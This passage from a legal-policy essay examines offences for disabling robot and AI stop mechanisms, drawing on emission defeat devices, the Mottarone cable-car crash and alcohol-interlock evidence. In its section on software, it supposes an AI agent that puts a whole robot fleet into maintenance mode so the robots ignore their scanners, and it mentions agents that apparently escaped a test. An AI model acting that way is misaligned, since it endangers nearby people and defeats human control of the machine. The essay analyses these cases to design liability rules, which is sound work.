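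The US locomotive rules cover only equipment on the locomotive that checks whether the driver is alert and obeying signals, or that records data. The Federal Railroad Administration's policy statement includes dead-man controls and event recorders, but not radios. Protecting the recorder makes sense for robots too, because someone who disables a stop switch has a reason to wipe the log. A law for robots should also cover radios, since a handheld stop button depends on one.

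A list of protected parts tells people exactly what they must leave alone, but it goes out of date. For AI-controlled machines it would be better to protect whatever makes the machine stop, or stay disconnected, when someone operates the switch, including the wiring, the reset, the speed limit and the log. Some of these don't look like safety equipment. A speed limit may be one number in a settings file, so the law should also require the maker to identify the protected parts in the manual. Otherwise a court might convict someone for changing a setting they couldn't have recognised as part of the stop function.

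The law must define the prohibited acts as carefully as the device. Italy punishes anyone who removes or damages a safety device, or who fails to install one. The worker with the two pieces of wire neither removed nor damaged the button, so a court would have to read "remove" broadly to convict. German law also covers altering a device or making it unusable. The locomotive rules define disabling a device to include materially impairing it, and section 1201 defines circumvention to include avoiding or bypassing a lock.

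"Impair" is the most useful of these words for a software-controlled robot. Suppose an update doubles a cart robot's top speed. The button still opens its contacts, but the stopping distance more than triples. Nobody has removed or bypassed anything, but a person in front of the robot has lost most of the protection the button gave.

A law that punishes only the act of disabling a safety device also misses people who keep operating the equipment with the device disabled. The 2006 study found that most bypasses in German factories stayed in place after the task that prompted them was finished. The locomotive rules make it a separate violation to operate a train, or permit someone to operate it, knowing that a safety device on the leading locomotive is disabled.

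### What the person must have known

A worker who bridges the contacts to keep the robot moving acts intentionally. If he pulls cables out of a cabinet knowing that one may belong to the stop circuit, he is reckless. If he doesn't realize this but a careful person would have, he is negligent. Under strict liability he is guilty in all three cases, and so is someone who disabled the device despite taking every precaution.

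Section 8 covers the reckless worker at the cabinet. Germany requires intent or knowledge, so he would probably not be convicted there. Italy's article 437 requires intent. A separate Italian offence covers negligence, with a maximum of one year in prison, but it applies only to firefighting and rescue equipment.

Under the locomotive rules, a person who disables a safety device is liable only if they did so wilfully, and a person who runs the train is liable only if they knew the device was disabled. The railway company is liable without proof that anyone knew. This division seems fair because the company can inspect every locomotive and a driver can't.

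A drafting slip can change who is guilty. Ireland's version of section 8, in the Irish Statute Book, forbids interference "intentionally, recklessly or without reasonable cause". Because the last phrase follows "or", it adds another way to commit the offence instead of giving a defence to people with a good reason. The wording still covers a technician who intentionally disconnects a sensor for an excellent reason. A drafter who wants a defence has to write "and without reasonable cause".

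### Five people and a model offence

The most useful parts of these laws can be combined into a model offence:

1. Nobody may intentionally or recklessly remove, bypass or impair a machine's stop (its emergency stop, its isolation switch or a sensor that halts it to protect people), or anything that the stop needs in order to work.
2. Nobody may run a machine, or allow others to run it, knowing that its stop is disabled.
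3. Nobody may supply a product that is mainly designed or marketed for disabling such stops.
4. Repairs and tests are exempt if other measures keep people safe during the work. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly returns the machine to normal use without restoring and checking the stop loses the exemption.

A technician might lock off a robot's battery, disconnect a faulty laser scanner for twenty minutes, then reconnect the scanner and test it. Under the model, she is exempt. Under section 8, a court probably would not call competent repair "interference", but nothing in the section guarantees that. The Clean Air Act explicitly permits disabling an emission control to repair or replace it, or as a necessary and temporary step in repairing something else, provided that the control works properly afterwards.

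If the technician forgets to reconnect and test the scanner, she keeps the exemption, because forgetting is negligent rather than reckless. Her employer may still be guilty of breaching the general duty to keep workers safe. It seems right to hold the employer liable, because the employer can require a checklist and a second person's signature, which prevent forgetting better than threatening the technician with punishment would.

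#### The researcher

The model law exempts a researcher who buys a robot and tries to defeat its stop mechanism behind a fence, with nobody inside, because the fence keeps people safe. The exemption doesn't depend on the researcher's motives, so the same test on a public pavement would be an offence, however valuable the results.

Section 1201 may be the greater obstacle. To study the stop, the researcher may have to break the encryption on the robot's software, which is a copyrighted work. The Librarian of Congress grants three-year exemptions to section 1201, and one covers good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device. The research must take place in an environment designed to avoid harm to the public. The exemption does not cover the section's separate ban on supplying circumvention tools, so a researcher who is allowed to break the encryption may still be unable to share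 the program used to do it.

The model has a similar weakness, because publishing code that demonstrates how to defeat a stop could count as supplying a product designed to disable stops. A workable law would also need to exempt reporting a flaw to the maker, and publishing it once the maker has had time to repair it.

#### The manager

A shift manager notices tape over a robot's scanner and leaves it there because deliveries are late. He hasn't touched the scanner, so he hasn't obviously interfered with it. British prosecutors could turn to two other sections of the 1974 act. Section 7 requires employees to take reasonable care of others, and section 37 makes directors and managers guilty of their company's offences if they consented to them, connived at them or caused them by neglect. But courts generally apply section 37 to people who run the business, so a shift manager may be too junior.

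Under the second rule of the model, he is guilty if the prosecutor can show he knew about the bypass. A manager who suspects a bypass might avoid that aisle so that he never finds out for certain. The law can cover this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as US courts often do.

#### The maker

If an engineer warned that the update doubling the cart robot's top speed would leave it unable to stop in time, and a director released the update anyway, the maker has recklessly impaired the stop.

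Perhaps more often, no single person knows enough. One team knows that the speed limit has changed, and another knows that the certified stopping distance assumed the old limit. Courts in many countries look for a senior person whose state of mind they can attribute to the company. Here there isn't one, so a criminal offence that depends on recklessness will not cover this maker. The Clean Air Act avoids the problem for new vehicles. Until a vehicle reaches its first buyer, anyone who removes an emission control or makes it inoperative breaks the law, whatever they knew. A similar rule for updates, with a civil penalty rather than prison, would give the maker a reason to put the two teams in touch.

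#### The seller

A website sells a plug that fits into a robot's stop circuit and makes both channels look healthy. The seller has never been near the robot, so section 8 applies at most indirectly, through the general law on helping or encouraging crime. The plug also has a legitimate use, because technicians fit something similar to find out whether a fault is in the button or the relay.

Section 1201 bans such a product if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller knowingly markets it for that purpose. Under the Clean Air Act, the seller of a part is liable if one of the part's principal effects is to defeat an emission control and the seller knows, or should know, that buyers will use it that way. Advertising the product with the phrase "no more nuisance stops" would be strong evidence under either law. A bright orange plug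 that limits the robot to walking pace would be much easier to defend as a diagnostic tool.

### When software disables the stop

None of the five cases involves an AI acting on its own. Suppose a warehouse gives an AI agent a delivery target and access to the robots' maintenance accounts. The agent finds that robots in maintenance mode ignore their scanners, and switches the whole fleet to that mode.

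The agent has committed no offence, because only a person can. In law, a "person" is a human being or a body that the law treats as one, such as a company. Like an AI agent, a company can't go to prison, but a court can fine it, and the people who run it want to avoid that. An AI agent has no property for a court to take. A court could order the owner to delete it, but that would be a safety measure rather than a punishment, and identical copies might be running elsewhere. Legislatures could give software legal personality, but they have shown little interest. The European Parliament suggested an "electronic person" status for robots in 2017, but it was never adopted, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a person.

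Liability therefore has to reach someone behind the agent. If a manager told the agent to get around the scanners, the manager is as guilty as if he had taped them over himself. If the developer had seen the agent do this in tests and sold it without a warning, a prosecutor could argue recklessness. Perez compares this to Volkswagen, where managers and engineers intentionally used software to cheat emissions tests on diesel cars.

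The hard case is an agent that disables a safety device when nobody told it to or foresaw that it would. Perez argues that the law on stopping machines has always assumed that people might resist a stop but machines would not, and that agentic AI breaks this assumption. The US government's current instruction to prosecutors, Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026, gives priority to cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". This wording describes someone who planned to use AI that way, so it fits poorly with an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents seem to have found their own way out of a test.

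Offences based on a duty work better here because the prosecutor doesn't have to prove a guilty mind. Under the 1974 act, employers must protect their workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable, and manufacturers have a similar duty for equipment used at work. Once the prosecutor has shown a risk, the defendant has to prove that it did what was reasonably practicable. Under Schedule 3A, breaching these duties carries the same two-year maximum sentence as breaching section 8. The warehouse's operator would have to explain why a delivery agent had a maintenance password.

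People who are hurt can also sue. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an Out-Law article from the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that businesses and individuals can be liable for harm from AI even if they didn't intend it. The grounds for liability include an employer's responsibility for staff who use AI, professional negligence, and product liability, which can apply regardless of fault.

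A fifth rule would adapt the model offence to AI by requiring whoever runs an AI-controlled machine to ensure that the AI cannot alter the stop, and making them liable if they fail, whether or not anyone intended the result. An inspector could check compliance by looking at wiring and access rights, and a court would not have to decide what the AI intended.

### What has been proposed for AI

The most detailed draft on tampering is *The Autonomous Systems Tampering Act* (2026), by Kavanagh Industries, a small private company in Michigan. It is written as a federal statute but has no official standing. It names no sponsor, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced it. It would also depend on a constitutional amendment that the company drafted and a certification agency that doesn't exist. The draft is still useful because it tries to close every loophole, which shows the drawbacks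 of doing so.

The draft protects the certified hardware, firmware and software that constrain a machine able to act physically without continuous human control. Nine acts are forbidden. They include tampering with an emergency stop, weakening the constraints through an over-the-air update, jamming or spoofing signals, cheating on certification, and destroying logs. The penalties for individuals are far heavier than in any of the existing laws:

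| State of mind | Harm | Prison | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | None | Up to 5 years | $500,000 |
| Knowing | None | 5 to 15 years | $2 million |
| Wilful | None | 10 to 20 years | $5 million |
| Any | Serious injury | 15 to 30 years | $10 million |
| Any | Death | 25 years to life | $25 million |

A technician who forgets to reconnect a robot's scanner could go to prison for five years even if nobody is hurt. If the robot then kills someone, the minimum sentence is 25 years, the same as for a person who disabled the scanner on purpose. A company whose employee breaks the rules at work would pay at least $50 million per count, which would put most small warehouses out of business.

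Even a proper repair might be illegal under the draft, which forbids anyone to "physically modify, remove, disable, or defeat" a protected component and has no exception for repair. Read literally, that covers replacing a worn-out stop button with a new one. The ban on modifying firmware could also prohibit an update that fixes a flaw in the stop.

The company defends the lack of a research exemption by arguing that manufacturers would use one to justify putting undertested systems in the field. This is a reasonable worry, and the law should address it by tying the exemption to safe conditions instead of a stated purpose. The commentary nearly does this by allowing researchers to study failures in isolated laboratories, on systems that aren't in use. But a court would apply the proposed statute, which rules out any exception for research "however characterized".

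The draft is severe, but it has gaps. The rule against tolerating known tampering applies only to senior officers, so the shift manager who ignores the tape would probably escape punishment. Selling bypass kits is not among the nine acts. The ban on compromising the supply chain might cover a kit that a factory installs, but it less clearly covers a plug that the owner buys online.

Kavanagh Industries would also require anyone responsible for a machine to report a dangerous defect within 72 hours and take the affected machines out of use within 24. These duties are sensible, and so is the protection for employees who report violations. But the threat of prison for negligence could discourage people from reporting. A small contractor who discovers his own mistake would have to report himself for a crime that carries up to five years in prison. He would face at least five years for staying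 silent, but only if someone found out, so he might well take that risk.

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and Alex Sobel introduced, has backing in the British Parliament. According to Out-Law, it would create offences to support a ban on developing superintelligent AI, with large fines or prison as possible penalties. Out-Law mentions no offence of disabling a stop, but the definition of the banned systems is related, since it depends on their ability to "circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities concerned. A developer could therefore be guilty of building a system that can defeat a stop, but the ban would not cover a person who cut the wires to an ordinary robot's stop button. Bills like this, which an individual MP introduces without government support, rarely become law.

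### Punishing people who stop a machine needlessly

A law that protects stop buttons must also cover people who press them for fun. In Germany, section 145 sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for disabling protective devices and up to one year for misusing emergency calls and distress signals. Section 8 of the British act forbids misuse as well as interference, so an employee who kept halting a robot as a joke might already be committing an offence.

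London's railway byelaws are the clearest example for the public. They apply to the Underground, the Docklands Light Railway and the Overground, according to TfL's *Byelaws*. Perez quotes two of the rules, which forbid stopping an escalator except "in an emergency" and activating an emergency or communications system "without reasonable cause". The maximum fine is level 3 on the standard scale, currently £1,000 in England. The *London Cable Car Byelaws 2012* contain almost the same two rules.

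The two phrases can lead to different results. Suppose a rider sees a coat caught in an escalator, believes a person is underneath, presses the button, and then finds only a coat. The rider clearly had reasonable cause, but it is less certain whether there was an emergency. Someone who has to think about that question may not press the button.

The Strategic Rail Authority's *Railway Byelaws* (2005), which cover the national railway, also use both phrases and treat staff differently under each. Employees on duty are exempt from the rule on stopping lifts, escalators and trains, because stopping them is part of the job, but they need reasonable cause like everyone else under the rule on emergency alarms. A warehouse could make the same distinction between a worker who halts one robot to clear a jam and one who triggers the alarm that halts the whole fleet.

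An old railway byelaw in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, punished people who "wilfully, wantonly, or maliciously" stopped a lift or an escalator. Its focus on motive protects a rider who makes an honest mistake better than the word "emergency" alone does, although "wilfully" could still cover anyone who meant to press the button.

Needless stops are disruptive. Perez reports that one train operator, Greater Anglia, counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. The culprits are hard to catch because anyone nearby could have pressed the button. A robot's log can record when someone pressed its button but not who did, unless a camera was running.

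For AI-controlled machines, the law should favour the person who presses the stop button. A bystander who stops a robot whenever there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody is trapped will be wrong nine times out of ten, but should still press the button every time. An offence of needless stopping should therefore apply only to people who knew that there was no danger. It should also cover false stop commands sent over a network, because one message could halt a hundred robots and the sender is unlikely to have honestly believed that somebody was in danger.

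## Whether punishing circumvention reduces it

A penalty deters people when the cost they expect from it is greater than what they gain by breaking the law. The expected cost is the chance of punishment, *p*, as the person judges it, times the cost of the punishment, *F*. To deter, it has to exceed the gain, *G*:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a warehouse manager would save $3,000 by bypassing a robot's safety scanner, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a $50,000 fine. The expected cost is $500, so the bypass still looks worth $2,500. A legislature or an inspectorate could close that gap in several ways:

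| Chance of punishment | Fine | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50,000 | $500 |
| 1% | $300,000 | $3,000 |
| 6% | $50,000 | $3,000 |
| 60% | $5,000 | $3,000 |

According to the formula, the policies in the last three rows deter equally well but cost the state very different amounts. Raising the statutory fine costs almost nothing, while catching 60 per cent of offenders takes many inspectors. Durlauf and Nagin analyse the same trade-off for prison by comparing combinations of arrest rate and sentence length that have the same product. If people behaved as the formula predicts, rare but very large fines would be the cheaper way to protect stop devices.

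### Certainty and severity

The evidence suggests that punishing circumvention doesn't reduce it. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, Nagin concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He finds five studies persuasive, but sets aside most of the older ones because they compared crime rates with levels of punishment and couldn't show which was affecting the other.

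One of the five studies was a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines. An imminent threat of jail, even briefly, made them much more likely to pay. The other four looked at longer or harsher sentences. In California, people with two convictions under the "three strikes" law faced 25 years or more for a third. Police arrested them about 20 per cent less often than similar people who had been tried for a second such offence but convicted of a lesser one. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crime had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida did not noticeably commit fewer crimes on turning 18, when adult courts take over. In a national survey, young men who reached that age thought jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points more likely than before, but there was no convincing sign that they offended less.

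Nagin infers that a short, near-certain penalty deters far better than none, but that adding years to a long sentence does little. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's research arm, the NIJ, also ranks certainty above severity, but it draws on an earlier review by Nagin and so adds little independent support. Tyler (2025) puts certainty first, speed second and severity last. Nagin is more doubtful about speed, because some people would rather get a punishment over with.

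None of these studies involved people bypassing safeguards on machines, so the results may not fully carry over. One of Nagin's explanations is that people who are arrested can lose the respect of friends and family, and perhaps a job, whatever the court decides later. An inspector's visit may bring little of that shame in a factory where the boss already knows about the bypass, as was common in the German surveys.

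The chance of punishment is also a product of several chances. If there is a 20 per cent chance that an inspector visits, a 50 per cent chance that the inspector notices the bypass and a 10 per cent chance that the case then goes to court and ends in a fine, the overall chance is 1 per cent. Doubling any of the three doubles the total. Nagin's conclusion implies that doubling the chance of a visit or of detection would deter more than doubling the chance of a successful prosecution, since most of the deterrent effect seems to come from the risk of getting caught.

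### Diesel pickups and Volkswagen

Disabling a diesel pickup's emission controls can add horsepower and improve mileage, so owners have a reason to do it. A 2020 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that people had removed the controls from about 550,000 diesel pickups over the previous decade, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. The removals caused 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxide emissions.

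Tampering was illegal throughout that decade. The figure shows that conduct can be common even when it is banned, but not how many trucks owners would have altered without the ban.

The size of the penalties may help explain the number. Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won’t pursue jail time for diesel deleting* (2026) lists civil penalties of $45,268 for each tampered engine and $4,527 for each event or device. An ordinary owner faces the lower figure. Suppose, as an invented example, that the change is worth $3,000 to an owner and that a garage makes $1,000 on each truck. The owner would still benefit on average unless the chance of paying the penalty exceeded about two in three. For a garage facing the higher figure, the work would stop being worthwhile at a chance of about one in 45. The same law might therefore restrain a garage and hardly affect its customers.

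Volkswagen cheated on a larger scale, with software that reduced emissions during official tests. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine, plus $1.5 billion in civil settlements. University researchers had helped to expose the scheme by measuring emissions on the road instead of in a laboratory. Until then, engineers and managers who thought the software was undetectable could consider even a multi-billion-dollar penalty unlikely. It is hard to tell whether the fine improved compliance afterwards, because the EPA's total covers a whole decade and can't show whether owners altered fewer pickups after 2017. A fine against a carmaker may also have little effect on pickup owners.

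On 21 January 2026 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to stop bringing criminal cases over this kind of tampering and to drop the pending ones. The order could affect more than a dozen cases and more than 20 investigations, according to CBS News. It rests on the theory that the Clean Air Act's criminal provisions do not cover the diagnostic software in emission controls. A convicted garage owner had raised that theory in an appeal that was still undecided, and career lawyers at the EPA disagreed with it. Guillén (2026) reports in *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* that civil enforcement may continue.

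The change also affected people courts had already punished. In March, a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts, a vehicle parts supplier, and cancelled the rest of its criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented the company.

A mechanic's risk of prison for tampering, *p*, fell to almost zero in a day, although Congress had not changed the statute. If tampering now rises, that would be some evidence that the threat of prison had reduced it. But the administration was loosening other vehicle rules at the same time, which would make a rise hard to interpret. No count of tampering since the order appears to exist yet.

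### Chase and Mottarone

Congress required railways to fit continuous brakes in 1893, as Perez notes, but individual employees only became liable for disabling safety equipment nearly a century later. On 4 January 1987, near Chase, Maryland, three Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and 16 people died. The engineer later admitted that he had smoked marijuana. A whistle in the cab should have alerted him to the signal, but somebody had muffled it with tape. In 1988 Congress made individuals liable for wilful breaches of railway safety rules, and the tampering rules in part 218 followed.

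No study appears to have measured whether those rules reduced tampering. Accident figures alone could not show whether they did, because regulators made other changes after Chase that could also have prevented a similar collision. They required automatic braking equipment on freight locomotives that used the line, expanded drug testing and began certifying locomotive engineers. Automatic braking would prevent such a collision even if a crew taped over the whistle, although it is another device that someone could disable.

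Before the Mottarone cable car crash in 2021, Article 437 of Italy's penal code punished people who intentionally removed safety devices, with up to ten years in prison if a disaster followed. On 23 May that year, the hauling cable of the cable car, above Lake Maggiore, snapped near the top station. An emergency brake should have gripped the fixed cable that carried the car, but clamps held the brake open. The car slid backwards, hit a pylon and fell, killing 14 people.

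The service manager, Gabriele Tadini, had disabled the brake because it kept locking on its own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge lays blame in deadly Italy cable car crash on technician* (2021). TGCOM24 reported that he said he had done so ten times in 15 days. ANSA's *Cable car disaster three confess after being held* (2021) quotes the chief prosecutor as saying the risk was taken "in the conviction that the cable would never break".

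Anyone who believed the cable would hold had little reason to fear article 437, because nobody would be hurt and nobody would investigate, whereas each false stop halted the service at once. Doubling the maximum sentence would hardly have changed that reasoning, but frequent unannounced inspections might have. If the brake was out of action for a whole day each time, an inspector who came on a random day in that fortnight had a two-in-three chance of finding the clamps. Prosecutors said the monthly checks on the cables had not taken place, according to ANSA's *Eight face trial over Mottarone cable car disaster* (2023).

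No trial ever tested whether the offence applied to these facts. In July 2024 a judge ruled out the intentional offences and the workplace safety charges (Tresca, 2024, *Per la tragedia del Mottarone chiesta la modifica dei capi d'imputazione*). Article 437 concerns accidents at work and the dead were passengers, which may explain part of the ruling. Prosecutors resisted, and in October the judge sent the file back to them, which meant a second preliminary hearing (VareseNews, 2024). Their new charges were endangering transport and negligently causing a disaster, deaths and injuries. They left out the removal of safety devices (VareseNews, 2025, *Chiuse di nuovo le indagini per la tragedia della funivia del Mottarone*).

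The case ended on 18 September 2025, more than four years after the crash, with three plea deals. Tadini received four years and five months, and Luigi Nerini, who owned the operating company, received three years and ten months. The technical director, Enrico Perocchio, received four years and eleven months according to Camurani's *A Verbania tre patteggiamenti e due proscioglimenti per la tragedia del Mottarone* (2025), but a year less according to stol.it's *Seilbahnunglück am Lago Maggiore*. Camurani reports that none of the three would serve his sentence in prison. According to stol.it, all three were free in June 2026 while a court considered their requests for alternatives to prison. That month, prosecutors at the Court of Auditors, which pursues losses to public funds, claimed about €15 million from the three jointly, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Mottarone, la Corte dei conti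 chiede 15 milioni ai tre* (2026).

The disaster shows a heavy maximum sentence failing to deter when the chance of getting caught seems small, as Nagin would expect. Article 437 may still deter other operators, because cases where someone leaves a brake alone for fear of prosecution don't get reported.

### Alcohol interlocks

Much better data exist on alcohol interlocks, which are breathalysers connected to a car's ignition that keep the car from starting if the driver has been drinking. Many US courts and licensing agencies require one after a drink-driving offence. Interlocks are fairly comparable to a robot's stop, because they physically prevent something dangerous and their users often want to get round them. Doing so can be an offence in itself, as in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Circumvention of, or tampering with, an ignition interlock device*.

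Elder, Voas and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*, reviewed 15 studies. While an ignition interlock was fitted, re-arrests for drink-driving were a median of 67 per cent lower than among drivers with suspended licences, according to Safety+Health's *Ignition interlocks reduce alcohol-impaired driving*. After the device was removed, re-arrests returned to about the level of the comparison groups.

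Generally, fewer than 10 per cent of eligible offenders joined these programmes, so those who did may have been unusually careful. A randomised trial in Maryland, described in Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction*, avoided this problem by assigning 698 drivers to an interlock for a year and 689 to a control group. While the interlocks were fitted, the interlock group reoffended at a little over a third of the control group's rate. *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism*, a Cochrane review, combined this trial with ten others that weren't randomised. It found no evidence of a benefit after the interlocks were removed.

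WSIPP, a public research institute in Washington State, found instead that the effect shrank by 38 per cent after the device was removed but did not disappear. Its studies covered repeat offenders monitored by a government agency, which may explain some of the difference. Under both findings, the device is more effective while it is in the car.

#### How often drivers get round them

These results show that a physical barrier works, but they provide less evidence about whether it works to punish people who defeat it, as many do. In the Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Ignition Interlock Pilot Program Evaluation* (2012), 21 per cent of drivers with an interlock had tampered with it at least once. Those who tampered made 11.6 attempts on average, so evidently many of them tried again after the first attempt.

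Not fitting the device was more common than tampering with it. In that evaluation, 56 per cent of drivers installed one as ordered, up from 33 per cent under earlier laws. Out of every 100 drivers, 44 never fitted it and about 12 fitted it and tampered. Another 8 per cent of those with an interlock started the car fewer than ten times a month, perhaps because they were driving another car. In April 2026 fewer than half of the drivers under such orders in Washington were complying, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Despite state law, most people ordered to use ignition interlock device*.

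A requirement can help even when many people ignore it. Automotive Fleet reports that after Washington extended its interlock law to everyone convicted of drink-driving, reoffending fell by 12 per cent among the drivers affected, although only about a third of them installed the device. If the whole fall came from that third, their reoffending dropped by about 36 per cent. The comparison was over time, so changes in policing or drinking may also have contributed.

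Elder and colleagues describe how interlock makers responded to tampering. Newer interlocks require the driver to hum while blowing, which takes practice and makes it harder to have a friend blow instead. They also detect filtered air, reject samples that are too small and require further tests at random while the engine is running. These features, combined with a service visit every 30 days, made undetected circumvention very difficult. The remaining weakness was that nobody learned of an attempt until the next visit.

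#### Penalties for breaking the rules

The closest evidence on punishment comes from laws that extend the ignition interlock period for drivers who break its rules. GHSA (2023), the association of US state highway safety offices, found such laws in 33 states and the District of Columbia, and compared reoffending in states with and without them. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study finds ignition interlock compliance-based removal laws help reduce drunk driving* reports that these laws can help reduce repeat offences. That result concerns drink-driving rather than tampering, and states that adopt these laws may also police drink-driving more strictly. Extending the period also keeps the interlock in place for longer, which would reduce offences even if the threat of an extension deterred nobody.

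Elder and colleagues cite a study that more clearly suggests threats matter. When courts offered electronically monitored home arrest as the alternative to an interlock, about two thirds of offenders chose the interlock. Home arrest was unpleasant, immediate and close to certain for anyone who refused the device, much like the threat of jail in the trial with unpaid fines.

### The case for an offence

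The best argument for making circumvention a crime is that the law can then reach people who profit from other people's bypasses. Suppose a website sells 2,000 plugs that fool a robot's stop circuit, and makes $40 on each. Inspectors would struggle to find the buyers, who are spread across 2,000 warehouses, but the seller is easier to find because it has to advertise. If the seller expects a 30 per cent chance of a $500,000 fine, the expected fine is $150,000, nearly twice the $80,000 profit. The seller also can't blame a jammed conveyor or a late delivery, as a buyer might.

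Penalizing managers is promising for a similar reason. They gain from the extra output, can order the bypass removed, and could lose their careers if convicted. The German surveys found more bypassing where managers tolerated it, which fits this argument, but they compared workplaces at a single point in time and did not test the effect of any penalty.

Making circumvention an offence also lets an inspector who finds tape over a scanner act on the tape itself, without first proving that the workplace as a whole was unsafe. A worker whose boss tells him to bridge a stop button can refuse more easily if bridging it is a crime. Supporters add that a criminal offence marks the act as serious. That could matter to operators who rate the danger of a bypass much lower than inspectors do, but no study appears to have measured whether a new offence changes their view of the danger.

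### What an offence can cost

The threat of prosecution gives people a reason to hide a bypass, and perhaps the fault that led to it. A technician who reports that a brake has locked by itself ten times may have to explain how the machine kept running. Direct evidence of this effect is scarce, and employers can cause the same silence without the threat of prosecution. After the Mottarone crash, which killed 14 people, a man who had reportedly been threatened with dismissal for reporting problems gave investigators recordings of conversations, according to VareseNews (2021).

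Aviation offers better evidence on reporting. In 2001 Denmark protected air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes that they reported, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The reform also made reporting compulsory, so the rise can't all be attributed to the protection. Still, the size of the rise suggests that controllers had been leaving many incidents unreported. A law against circumvention could similarly exempt from punishment anyone who reports a bypass before an accident and restores the device.

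The evidence on security research consists mostly of individual cases. In 2001 the computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a paper on weaknesses in digital music protection after the recording industry warned them of possible action under US copyright law. They presented it later that year. Such cases show that a legal threat can delay publication, but nobody can count the projects that such threats stopped researchers from starting. Even a short delay in reporting a flaw in a robot's stop switch could matter, because every robot of the same model may share the flaw.

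These drawbacks depend heavily on how the offence is worded. Penalties for negligent mistakes give honest people the strongest reason to stay quiet, while penalties for selling bypass kits give them hardly any.

### Inspection, logs and other ways to keep a stop working

A small penalty that is prompt and likely can deter circumvention more than a large one that is rarely imposed. Suppose a worker loses 12 minutes a shift to a scanner's false stops, and the time is worth $25 an hour. Bypassing the scanner gains the worker $5 a shift. If the chance of a $50,000 fine is one in 100,000 on any shift, the expected fine is 50 cents. Suppose instead that the robot's controller detects 90 per cent of bypasses by the next shift and prevents the robot from starting until a supervisor has spent half an hour with the worker restoring the scanner. The expected loss is then 27 minutes, or about $11, so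 the worker would be better off not bypassing the scanner, even without any court action.

The example assumes that workers care about lost minutes as much as lost money, and that the supervisor wants the scanner working, which isn't true everywhere. Outside inspectors are most useful where management is part of the problem. Nagin finds that police can deter crime by their presence alone. Visible, unannounced factory inspections may work similarly.

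Event logs cheaply raise the chance of detection, but only if somebody acts on them. The State of Oregon's *Stakeholder Feedback About Oregon’s Alcohol Ignition Interlock Device Program* names two main problems with the state's interlocks: agencies cannot easily share the data in real time, and violations are hard to monitor and enforce.

Licence suspension has a mixed record. Elder and colleagues write that it had the strongest evidence of the traditional penalties for drink-driving, ahead of jail and fines, yet many suspended drivers kept driving. A ban is easier to enforce on a railway because a disqualified engineer doesn't have a locomotive of their own to drive. Warehouse robots fall between the two. An employer can withdraw a worker's access to the controls, but in most places neither the worker nor the company needs a licence that could be revoked.

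Making manufacturers liable puts responsibility on the party that can change the design. It helps most when the way the device works leads people to bypass it, for instance by stopping a robot because of hanging plastic film. But manufacturer liability can't cover every case. In the Mottarone case, the court cleared two men from Leitner, the company that built the cable car. According to stol.it, the judge found that the contract did not make Leitner responsible for checking the cable, and that its employees had nothing to do with the clamps.

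Removing the motive does away with the need to catch anyone, but how far that is possible varies from device to device:

| Device | Why people disable it | Can the designer or owner remove the motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel emission control | More power, better mileage | Only partly, since the control itself imposes the cost |
| Alcohol interlock | To drive after drinking | No |
| Cable-car brake at Mottarone | It kept locking by itself | Yes, by repairing it or closing the line |
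| Robot's safety scanner | False stops | Largely, with better sensing or a changed route |
| Emergency stop on a hosted model | To keep the service earning | Hardly at all |

Penalties are most needed where the last column offers the least. For a warehouse scanner, a legislature could reasonably expect design rules and inspections to reduce circumvention more than prison terms would.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

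No study appears to have tested whether punishing people who disable a stop on an AI-controlled machine reduces the practice. The closest evidence comes from drivers with interlocks and from criminals whose offences didn't involve machines. It applies best to the staff who work around a robot, because they are much the same people whether AI or an ordinary program plans its route.

A law could greatly reduce bypassing and still leave a stop much less reliable than its certificate implies. According to its certificate, the two-channel stop in the earlier example should fail in about one emergency in 4,000. If workers bypass it 1 per cent of the time, it is unavailable in about one emergency in 98. If a new law cut bypassing by two thirds, as interlocks do for drink-driving, the stop would still be unavailable in about one emergency in 280, which is 14 times the certified rate.

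Companies that run hosted models may have far more to gain from keeping a system running than a warehouse manager does. The ordinary penalty in the AI Kill Switch Act is at most $2 million a day. A system that brings in $500 million a year, the bill's threshold, earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty exceeds its revenue. But a system that brings in $10 billion a year earns about $27 million a day, so its owner could keep it running, pay even the emergency rate of $20 million a day, and have revenue left over. Operating expenses, lawsuits and lost customers would reduce that gain, but a fixed daily fine still deters the largest companies least. A penalty tied to turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, avoids this problem.

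Government attackers whose country won't extradite its citizens have little to fear from another country's laws, as the attack on the Saudi plant's safety controllers suggests. AI software has nothing to lose, so the threat of punishment can only deter the people who train it, give it access and decide whether to check what it did. They may not foresee the circumvention, and a penalty can't make them avoid something they don't expect. But it can make them look harder for the risk beforehand, particularly if they are liable whether or not they foresaw it.

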